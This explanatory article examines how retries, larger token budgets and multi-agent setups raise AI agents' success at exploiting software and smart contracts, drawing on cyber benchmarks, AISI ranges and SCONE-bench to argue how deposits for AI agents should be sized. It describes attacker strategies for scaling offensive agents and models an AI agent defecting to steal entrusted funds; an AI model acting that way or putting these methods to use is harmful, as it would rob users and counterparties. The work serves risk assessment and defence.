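# How compute, repeated attempts and agent teams raise AI exploit success, and what this means for bounding an attacker's profit

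## What is being multiplied, and why does it matter for a bond?

An exploit is code or a series of actions that uses a software flaw to give an attacker something they should not have, such as a private file, control of a machine or other people's money. Finding the flaw and writing a working exploit used to take a skilled person. AI systems built on language models now do some of this work by themselves, and developers, universities and government institutes regularly test how often they succeed.

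The results are also relevant outside computer security, because AI systems have begun to buy, sell and hold funds for others. One proposal for keeping them honest is to make each one deposit money that it loses if it steals. Whoever sets the size of that deposit needs to know how much a theft would earn. That depends partly on how often attacks succeed, but a measured success rate applies to a model under particular test conditions, and an attacker can choose different ones.

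### Agents, attempts and verifiers

Suppose a savings club runs as a program on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. Members send money to the program, which records how much each person sent, and each member can later withdraw their share. A mistake in the withdrawal rule lets anyone who finds it take out more than they paid in. An attacker gives a language model the program's code and a private copy of the ledger to practise on, and tells it to end up with more money than it started with.

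A language model only produces text, so the software around it has to turn that text into actions, such as running a command or sending a trial payment to the practice copy, and return the result to the model. The model then picks its next action, and the loop continues until the model finishes or something stops it. A language model working in such a loop is an *agent*, and the software around it, including the agent's tools and memory, is the *scaffold*. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, also include in the scaffold how the agent explores, plans and breaks a task into parts.

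An *attempt* is one run of the agent on one target, from a fresh start. If the agent spends an hour on a wrong idea and gives up, the attacker can restore the practice copy, clear the agent's memory and start a second attempt. Wei and colleagues describe this as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent acts, reads the result and acts again, up to a maximum number of rounds. The outer loop starts a new attempt, up to a maximum number of attempts. The length of an attempt and the number of attempts are therefore limited separately.

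The usual limit on an attempt's length is a *token budget*, the most text that an agent may read and write in one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning tokens. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the paper's scaffold replaces the earlier part of a long attempt with a summary that the model writes. This technique, called context compaction, lets an attempt run far past that limit.

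A *verifier* is a check the attacker can use to learn reliably whether an attempt worked. For the savings club, the attacker checks whether their account on the practice copy holds more money than before. This does not require understanding the flaw or reading the agent's work. Wei and colleagues argue that computer security is unusually rich in such checks, since a deciphered message or access to a closed account proves that the attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues regard automatic feedback on correctness as realistic where running code or a formal proof can supply it, and as less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

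### Three settings for measuring success

Many capture-the-flag puzzles come from competitions for people, and one set that Wei and colleagues used comes from a contest for high-school students. The agent receives a task description and some files, and must find a weakness in the target to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. It gets credit only for submitting the right flag. McFadyen and colleagues drew on a suite of 71 such puzzles from their own employer, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covering skills such as attacking web applications, breaking encryption and working out how a finished program functions. Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack chains together dozens of steps across several machines, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

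Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, come closer to that. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved towards ranges because the puzzles lacked realism, had limited complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators report *success* both as the average number of steps an agent completes and as the share of attempts that reach the end. The difference matters when putting a value on the attack, because an agent that always gets halfway to a protected database may have stolen nothing. AISI also notes that its ranges lack active defenders and don't penalise agents for setting off alarms. Other groups now build ranges too. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open set that combines attacks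 on web applications with movement through internal networks, and its software verifies success from evidence.

Neither a flag nor a mock database has a market price. Xiao, Killian and colleagues observe that estimating the worth of a flaw in ordinary software requires speculation about who uses the program, what damage would follow and what the repair would cost.

Most of this speculation is unnecessary for smart contracts. They are programs on a blockchain, like the savings club, and they hold money and pay it out with no person in between, so an exploit can move the money directly. In November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error in Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies, to withdraw more than $120 million of other users' funds. Smart contracts are also easy to copy faithfully. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains that on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, every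 computer in the network gets the same result from the same starting state and the same sequence of transactions. A tester can therefore copy the state of the real ledger at some past moment into an isolated environment, called a *fork*, and run the agent there. An exploit that works on the copy would have worked on the original at that moment, provided that nobody else's transaction had come in between.

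An exploit succeeds in this setting if it gains money. In SCONE-bench, a benchmark of contracts that real attackers had already exploited, Xiao and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the agent's balance rises by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency, a threshold that excludes trivial trading gains. They convert the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the historical attack. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also grades exploits by their economic effect on past states of the ledger, using 541 real incidents on nine blockchains. Both groups drew their cases from DeFiHackLabs, a public catalogue of past attacks, so the two benchmarks are not independent samples of contracts.

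A dollar figure from such a test is revenue. Xiao and colleagues say they cannot derive profit from it because they selected contracts already known to be vulnerable. A real attacker has no such list and must also pay to search contracts that turn out to be sound. The figure also depends heavily on how much money each contract held at the time.

### What a bond is for

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* describes losses from smart contracts as often instant and irreversible. That makes deterring theft more attractive than trying to recover losses, but deterrence is difficult when the possible thief is anonymous software. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that agents increasingly deal with agents from other organisations and have to judge whether an unknown counterpart is trustworthy.

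Human markets rely a good deal on reputation, backed by the law. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why reputation may fail for software agents. An agent with a good record attracts business and earns fees in every period. At any point it can instead take part of the money it handles, lose its reputation and start again from a worse position, possibly under a new identity. If a new identity is cheap and a new record builds up quickly, the agent loses little by giving up the old one. A good record also makes taking the money more tempting, because customers entrust more to an agent that has one.

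A bond adds a loss that an agent cannot undo by changing its name. The agent or its operator deposits money in advance and forfeits it if someone establishes that the agent has broken the terms on which others trusted it. Writers on blockchains call the deposit a *stake* and the forfeiture *slashing*. *Mitigating Challenges in Ethereum's Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2024) calls a system robust when the cost of corrupting it is much greater than any profit from doing so. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that similar penalties could be useful among AI agents. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) mentions deposits of computing time instead of cash, and payments that stay in escrow until someone has verified the work. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for helping agents find and trust one another, includes checks backed by a stake among its three models of trust.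 In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant objected that a bond without any mechanism for disputes or verification gives too little security for most applications.

A thief can write off a small bond as a business expense, but a large one ties up honest agents' money while they work. Gatta and colleagues include this cost in their model, where it makes honest operation less attractive. A designer therefore cannot just demand an enormous sum, and has to estimate how much an agent would earn by defecting.

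That estimate is easier to make for some kinds of theft than for others. In *Tempting the Agent*, the dishonest agent keeps money that customers have already entrusted to it, so its gain is a fraction of the funds it handles. *STAKESURE* (2024) bounds the profit from attacking a blockchain secured by deposits, but first has to define exactly which transactions count towards that profit. In an exploit, the money sits in somebody else's contract, and the agent gets it only if it can find and use a flaw. Its gain therefore depends on its skill, which the puzzles, ranges and blockchain copies measure.

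### The shortcut

Multiplying a model's measured success rate by the value at stake is a simple but questionable way to set the size of a bond.

bond = success rate × value at stake

If a model succeeds 10% of the time and the savings club holds $1 million, the bond comes to $100,000. The reasoning resembles an insurer's. A one-in-ten chance of a million dollars is worth $100,000 on average, so an agent that stands to lose that much should have nothing to gain from trying. (Whether it does stand to lose that much depends on the chance that anyone detects the theft, which does not appear in the product.)

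Multiplying a probability by a loss is accepted practice in risk assessment, and benchmark scores already feed into such calculations. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used scores from two security benchmarks to inform human and simulated experts' estimates of the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. Their models have four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Multiplying only the last two factors in effect sets the number of attempts to one. The models also estimate damage to victims, which differs from the attacker's profit.

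The attacker chooses how many attempts to make and has no reason to match the number used in the test. That number also varies among published tests. Wei and colleagues list evaluations that allowed three, five, ten and twelve attempts per task, and thirty in Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An attacker with a verifier can keep trying until an attempt works or another no longer seems worth its cost.

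An attacker can also choose how long each attempt runs. Evaluators cap tokens, turns, time or spending to keep tests affordable and comparable, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains. AISI has used caps of 2.5 million tokens per task for tracking progress over the years, 50 million for its puzzles and 100 million for its ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the lowest of these caps, together with a simple scaffold, understates what models can do. AISI accepts this so that it can measure old and new models on one scale. That is a sound reason to cap a test, but it gives an attacker no reason to stop at the same limit. The attacker also decides how to divide a given amount of compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes *serial* compute, spent on one long attempt, from *parallel* compute, spread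 over several separate attempts.

In a test, the evaluator supplies the tools. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same simple scaffold so that they could compare one generation with the next. An attacker can add tools, reword the agent's instructions after each failure, redesign its workflow or train the model further on its own successful attempts. Wei and colleagues list all of these except added tools among an attacker's freedoms, along with more attempts and more rounds. The attacker does the training and workflow redesign before the attack, and can then use the improved agent against many targets.

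The attacker can also use a team of agents, for example one to plan and others to carry out parts of the plan, even if the published success rate comes from a single agent.

Published rates often come with too little information to tell which of these choices produced them. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on how others had run the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 omitted the token budget and 34 omitted the number of attempts per task. The 10% in the savings-club example could be the chance from one short attempt or from thirty long ones, and the shortcut would set the bond at $100,000 either way.

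## How much do repeated attempts raise success?

An attacker who can restore the target and try again can turn a small chance of success into a large one. The number of attempts needed depends on the chance of success in each one, and more attempts don't help if the agent is incapable of exploiting the target.

### One target

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of exploiting one particular contract each time it starts afresh. An attempt then fails with chance 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, two attempts both fail with chance (1 − p) × (1 − p), and *k* attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds:

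pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, pass@k is 18% after ten attempts, 64% after 50 and 90% after 114. The first few attempts each add nearly two percentage points. Later ones add less, because an attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two attempts from the same starting point can take different routes. The formula still applies to an agent that pursues the same wrong idea almost every time, but its p on that target is low. The formula fails when the attacker carries something over from one attempt to the next, because the attempts are then no longer independent. Wei and colleagues tested an agent whose instructions the model rewrote after each failure, so they had to count its successes directly.

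The formula also doesn't apply to repeated tries within one attempt. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) studied agents that could submit many candidate exploits in a single run. Of 175 runs in which the first candidate failed, 55 (31.4%) later produced a working exploit, but candidates after the second rarely succeeded. One agent submitted 28 candidates, correcting its mistakes along the way, and succeeded. Another submitted 243, mostly repeating itself, and ran out of time without a working exploit. Treating those 243 candidates as independent attempts would greatly overstate its chances.

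Measuring p on one target takes many runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs by four models against the same vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded fully in 85% of its runs. Claude Sonnet lost 39 of its 100 runs to errors from an overloaded service, and in 23 runs GPT-4o-mini used all 25 rounds without declaring that it had finished. A measured p can therefore include failures that have little to do with skill. An attacker can get past an overloaded service by retrying later, but an agent that runs out of rounds may need a longer attempt.

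### Estimating pass@k from a test

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) warned in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that substituting the measured success rate for p in the formula gives a biased estimate. The estimate is too low on average because the curve of pass@k against p flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the estimate less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

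Their alternative starts from *n* runs, of which *s* succeeded. It asks what share of all possible groups of k runs contains no success, and subtracts that share from one:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If one of ten runs succeeded, half of all possible groups of five contain that run, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The simple formula with a 10% success rate would give 41%. For a benchmark, the evaluator calculates the estimate for each task and then averages over the tasks. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100, and Wei and colleagues used twelve runs for k up to ten.

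The estimate only works for k up to n, and it is zero for every k if all n runs failed. A zero is weak evidence that a target is safe. If p is 2%, ten runs on a contract will all fail 82% of the time, but an attacker who makes 114 attempts will exploit it 90% of the time.

The best settings for one attempt may also differ from the best settings for a hundred. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. Wei and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a model on its own successful attempts. Longer training raised the model's pass@1 on the training puzzles but lowered pass@k at larger k, as its solutions became more alike. An evaluator who tunes an agent for a single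 attempt may therefore understate what it could do with many.

### Extra attempts need a verifier

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k samples is right, even if nobody could tell which one. Chen and colleagues compare it to an oracle that picks the best sample because it already knows the tests. On 164 short programming problems, one of their models solved 37.7% with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to choose a sample, but only 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.

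*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found a much wider gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it when more samples were taken. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. It produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems within 100 samples and to 98.44% within 10,000. When the researchers selected answers by majority vote or by another model's scores, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting fails when the correct answer appears only once in a thousand samples.

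An imperfect check causes a different problem. Suppose it wrongly passes a failed attempt with chance f. The share of passes that are genuine is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If p and f are both 2%, about half of all passes are false, no matter how many attempts the attacker makes. Brown and colleagues found faulty checks in ordinary programming. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to real software, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution.

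The thief in the savings-club example is better placed, because the balance on the practice copy measures exactly what the thief wants. This check can also count successes that an evaluator would reject. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents 898 known vulnerabilities in real software and asked for a working exploit of each. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured the flag on 226 of them, all of which a thief would have counted, but the researchers credited it with only 157 because it had used a different flaw from the assigned one in the other 69.

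An attacker without a practice copy of the target can still test a candidate exploit on the real one, though some targets record earlier failures or lock the attacker out.

### When targets differ

A benchmark's success rate is an average over many targets, so the formula for a single target doesn't apply to it. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of exploiting each contract in one group. In a second group, it has a 4% chance on half the contracts and no chance on the rest. A single attempt succeeds 2% of the time on average in both groups, but their success rates diverge as the agent makes more attempts.

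| Attempts per contract | Every contract has p = 2% | Half have p = 4%, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 43.5% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 50.0% |

The second group can never pass 50%. With *q* for the chance that the agent can exploit a target at all, and p for its chance per attempt if it can, the calculation becomes

chance of success after k attempts = q × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

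More attempts can only bring the chance of success closer to q. After ten attempts, the two groups differ by less than two percentage points, so it would be hard to tell them apart with a test that stops there.

An attacker can also learn about q from failures. After 50 failed attempts on one contract in the second group, the attacker should lower their estimate of the chance that it is exploitable from 50% to about 11%. The chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 2% to under 0.5%, whereas in the first group it would still be 2%.

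Repeated attempts can raise success less than an agent's average success rate suggests, because the agent may solve some puzzles every time and others never. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 web-security puzzles, three times each. The simplest agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, succeeded in 45 of 90 runs. With a 50% chance of solving each puzzle on every run, it would be expected to solve 87.5% of them at least once. It actually solved 19 of the 30, or 63%. It solved twelve puzzles in all three runs, two in two runs and five in only one, and never solved the other eleven.

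*MobileCybench* (2026) gave five agents two attempts at each task in finding flaws in mobile apps. The agent succeeded at least once in 77 pairings of agent and task, and both times in 47 of these. The rates published for each agent imply 250 pairings, so a single attempt succeeded 24.8% of the time, but when one attempt succeeded, the other also did about 76% of the time. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests defensive security work instead of exploits, allowed four attempts per task. Its leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 67.1% on a single attempt and passed 79.2% of the tasks at least once.

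| Source | Attempts per task | Success of a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchari and colleagues | 3 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| *MobileCybench* | 2 | 24.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% |
| *CWE-bench* | 4 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 98.8% |

In each case, putting the average success rate into the formula for one target overstates the benefit of retrying. But the average is not a safe upper limit, because the true success rate with retries is well above it.

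We can't tell from these tests how many of the unsolved tasks have p = 0 and how many are merely hard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some vulnerabilities in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit, and they don't have a known exploit for every task. A target's apparent difficulty isn't a dependable guide to p either. Huang and colleagues had a language model label each of their smart-contract cases easy, medium or hard, based on how long the exploit would take to write. The agent using GPT-5.5 captured an average of 39.8% of the original attacker's profit in the easy cases, 50.5% in the medium ones and 33.2% in the hard ones. Somebody setting a bond for one contract would learn little about p from such a label.

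### From exponential gains to a power law

Brown and colleagues found that success across a whole benchmark can keep rising over hundreds or thousands of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used stronger models, repaired 43%. On a set of competitive programming problems, a small model's success rate rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Repeated attempts didn't always help, and the Pythia family of models solved none of those programming problems even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

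They found that a simple curve often fits the share of tasks solved at least once:

share solved ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)), with a and b above zero

The constants a and b depend on the model and the tasks. As k grows, k^(−b) shrinks towards zero and the share solved approaches 100%. Wei and colleagues print the law with a negative b, which would make success fall towards zero as attempts increased. When most tasks are already solved, the unsolved share is roughly a × k^(−b), which is a power law. Halving the unsolved share then takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, or four times as many if b is 0.5 and sixteen times if b is 0.25.

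This is much slower than the formula for one target would suggest, where each extra attempt shrinks the chance of total failure by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They confirmed on 128 mathematics problems that failure fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over all the problems followed a power law because of the hardest ones.

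Suppose the tasks' values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1 / (k + 1). Ten attempts then leave 9.1% of the tasks unsolved, and 100 attempts leave about 1%. If every task had p = 50%, the average of the even spread, ten attempts would leave only 0.1%. With the even spread, the first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks, and most of the tasks left after k attempts have p below roughly 1/k. Solving nine tenths of the remaining tasks takes about ten times as many attempts in total.

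Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that, close to p = 0, the density of tasks with a given p is proportional to p^(b − 1):

density of tasks near p = 0 ≈ C × p^(b − 1)

For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Multiplying this by the density and adding up over all values of p gives the share that k attempts leave unsolved:

share unsolved ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Γ(b), the gamma function evaluated at b, is a constant for a given b. When b is smaller, more tasks have success rates close to zero, so the average improves more slowly with repeated attempts. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, if the average follows such a power law at large k, the tasks' success rates must be distributed this way near zero. If a benchmark does not have this concentration of very hard tasks, the unsolved share falls faster than any power law.

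An attacker's chance of exploiting a single contract follows the exponential curve for that contract, whatever a benchmark's average curve looks like. The power law describes an attacker who makes k attempts on each of many contracts. It always approaches 100%, so it can't describe a group that includes targets with p = 0, because those targets keep the group's success rate below 100%. A curve fitted to the first ten attempts may miss this ceiling completely.

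To forecast further ahead, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution of p from the number of successes on each task and the number of tasks on which every run failed. On artificial data with a known power law, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of fitting the average curve. It requires results for each task, which a published average doesn't provide, and an assumption about the shape of the distribution near zero, where the test provides the least information.

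### Repeated attempts on smart contracts

SCONE-bench contains 405 contracts from three blockchains that were attacked between 2020 and 2025. Fellows of two research programmes, MATS and Anthropic Fellows, released it in December 2025. Xiao and colleagues had three language models judge whether each attack was a fair test, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. This screening excluded thefts by means such as stolen private keys.

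In each run, an agent receives the contract's source code and information such as its balances, and has up to 60 minutes to write a script and test it on a copy of the ledger. The agent starts with a million units of the blockchain's currency, so lack of capital rarely prevents an exploit on the copy, though it might stop a real attacker with little money.

The researchers ran ten models and scored them by *best@8*, which keeps the best result of eight runs. When a run can only succeed or fail, best@8 counts a success if any of the eight runs worked. Together, the ten models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51.1%.

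That figure combines up to 80 runs per contract, eight for each of ten models, so it isn't any one model's success rate. We can infer very little from it alone about how often a single run succeeds. The average success rate per run would have been 0.64% if exactly one run in 80 had worked on each of the 207 contracts, and 51.1% if all 80 had. Anyone who sets a bond using 51% as the chance of success per attempt could overstate that chance by a factor of 80.

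Combining different models can also add successes that repeated runs of one model may not, because a target that one model almost never exploits may be within reach of another. In ExploitGym, each model made one attempt at each task. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, exploited 157 vulnerabilities within two hours. Adding the other models' successes brings the total to 190, and including some longer runs brings it to 239. Wang and colleagues note that more attempts might raise success further.

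The models may also have read about the older attacks during training, which could inflate the 51.1%. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of 34 such contracts, or 55.9%. Opus 4.5's training data ended later, so the researchers tested it on a smaller group of 20, and it alone exploited 13, or 65%. This result is easier to interpret because it comes from one model and at most eight runs per contract. With only 20 contracts, though, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%.

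When the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, each agent found two it could exploit, or 0.07%. Nobody knows how many of the others had a flaw that a second or eighth run would have found. The gap between 0.07% and the benchmark results still shows how much q depends on which targets an attacker or evaluator chooses.

Xiao and colleagues also found that extra runs helped the newest models less than they had helped models a year earlier. They attribute this to newer models finding the best course of action more efficiently and so wasting fewer runs. In the formula, this means that p has risen on the contracts the models can exploit. Running a model eight times instead of once raises the chance of success most when p is 26%, by about 65 percentage points. It adds only two points when p is 98% and seven when p is 1%. So extra runs help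 little when a model nearly always exploits some contracts and almost never exploits the rest.

The comparison measured the total money taken instead of the number of contracts exploited, and two of the 19 recent contracts accounted for 92% of the value. A newer model that reliably exploits those two will show little gain from extra runs, even if extra runs would still help on the other contracts. On the defensive tasks of CWE-bench, four attempts still added 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5, a much later model. As models improve, contracts that were out of reach can also move into the range where p is low but above zero, where an attacker gains a lot from repeated attempts.

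## How much does a larger token budget raise success?

More attempts don't help if every attempt is too short. If an agent needs at least ten million tokens to exploit a target, even a thousand attempts capped at two million tokens each will fail. In the formula q × (1 − (1 − p)^k), a larger token budget per attempt can raise p, the chance of success per attempt. It can also raise q by letting the agent exploit targets that it could never exploit in a short attempt.

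### What an agent does with a longer attempt

An agent with a small budget might read the savings club's code, test its first idea on the practice copy and run out of tokens when the test fails. With a larger budget, it can work out why the test failed, fix the mistake, look at other parts of the code and return to an idea it had dropped. Models have only recently become good at this. According to AISI, until about November 2025 extra budget rarely changed test results and mostly added to the cost. Many models lost track of their progress, failed to recover from errors or planned poorly over long tasks.

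Long attempts also depend on context compaction, which means summarising earlier work, because the text soon exceeds the model's context window, the most it can process at once. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the model did this whenever the text exceeded 130,000 tokens, about two thirds of the smallest context window among their models. The agent keeps whatever the summary contains, such as which ideas have already failed, but it may lose a detail that matters later.

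Budgets of tens of millions of tokens count everything the model reads, including text it rereads before each action. If an agent rereads 100,000 tokens each time, 50 million tokens last for about 500 actions.

### Rising success up to 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI published a study with Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models. Each ran some of its private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the agents solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Both older and newer models gained from larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more.

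Every doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to AISI's success rates:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(token budget)

Here b is the gain per doubling, so steady gains in success require exponentially growing budgets. In AISI's hypothetical example for a risk assessment, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The two budgets are about 4.6 doublings apart, so each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens.

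AISI's straight line must level off by 100% success, and it may bend well before that. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes tests of four agent systems on four benchmarks outside security, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents improved across the whole range, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens added less than the one before. Extending AISI's line far past 50 million tokens could therefore overstate an attacker's gain.

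However, individual runs were cheap. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, though a few approached $100. Large budgets are expensive for evaluators because they have to repeat many tasks many times. An attacker with one valuable target doesn't have to do that, and would care more about the cost per success. That cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises.

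AISI considers its samples large enough to show that success rises with budget, but too small to determine the true success rates. It also couldn't separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used long attempts.

### Capability curves and lower bounds

A single experiment can give the success rate at its full token budget and at every smaller one. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded in each attempt. The success rate at a smaller budget is the share of attempts that succeeded within that many tokens. In its July 2026 analysis, AISI calls a plot of this share against tokens a *capability curve*.

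A curve built this way can never fall, because it counts an attempt as successful from its first success onwards. This suits an attacker with a verifier, who can stop as soon as an exploit works. It would overstate a model's performance on a medical question if the model found the right answer and then switched to a wrong one.

If a model's success rate is still rising when the test reaches its token limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. They counted a model as improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling of the budget. That threshold is low, so some of these models may have had little left to gain. But AISI reports that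 the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million tokens.

A flat curve shows that more tokens no longer help this model with this scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues caution that other tools or ways of using the compute might still raise success, so a flat curve isn't an upper bound either.

Newer models tend to have steeper curves. Across the ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, the estimated share of average-difficulty puzzles that a model could solve in at least two of five attempts rose by about 49 percentage points. On the puzzles it could solve this often, its success rate per attempt rose by about 22 points. On the 27 puzzles that every model could solve at least twice, the newest model needed about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest. A budget that was too small for a given exploit in 2025 may therefore have been enough a year later. However,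 AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Where extra tokens add little

On some benchmarks outside security, extra tokens soon add little to the success rate. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks in real software, which evaluators usually run with up to about 16 million tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit to 30 million, the average success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, raising the limit from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points. Most of the gains came at smaller budgets, and AISI puts the improvement on the two benchmarks at about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

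A higher token limit can only help attempts that would have run out of tokens under the old one. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that were told whether each answer was right solved the task in 68.7% of attempts and ran out of tokens in just 0.3%. The other 31% ended because the researchers stopped any attempt in which the agent gave three or more equivalent answers in a row. This rule may have cut off some agents that would have recovered, but an agent that keeps proposing the same solution is unlikely to benefit much from another 14 million tokens.

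On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. If so, a longer attempt should help against the savings club, because the agent can test each idea on the practice copy. It should help less against a contract whose only exploit is very simple, because an agent that finds the flaw at all will probably find it early.

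### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's July analysis also compared how many tokens agents need with how long people take. It used 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. For each task, AISI took the successful run that had used the fewest tokens, out of all the runs by all the models. These minimums roughly followed a power law:

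tokens needed ≈ A × (human time)^β, with β between about 0.7 and 1.0

A is a constant. If β is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and if β is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

AISI roughly estimates that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. That is about a million-fold increase from a minute to a week, which is more than the fitted exponents imply. A week has about 10,000 minutes, so even with β at 1, a week-long task would need only 10,000 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

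AISI reports wide variation around the trend. The minimums also cover only tasks that some agent solved, and a task's minimum can fall whenever somebody runs another attempt. An attacker can't use the law to predict how many tokens a particular contract will take. But the law does explain why tests with a fixed token budget understate a model's ability. Agents run out of tokens first on the longest tasks, and those failures look like a lack of skill.

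### Time horizons under different budgets

Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success. Length means the time a human expert would take, and the model may be faster or slower. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

A model's 80% horizon is the task length, measured in human completion time, at which its success rate drops to 80%. AISI estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

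A larger token budget lengthens the horizon. AISI's July estimate for frontier models rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that in Lyptus Research's tests of attack skills, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex more than tripled when the budget rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens. Lyptus used a 50% chance of success, so its hours aren't directly comparable with AISI's.

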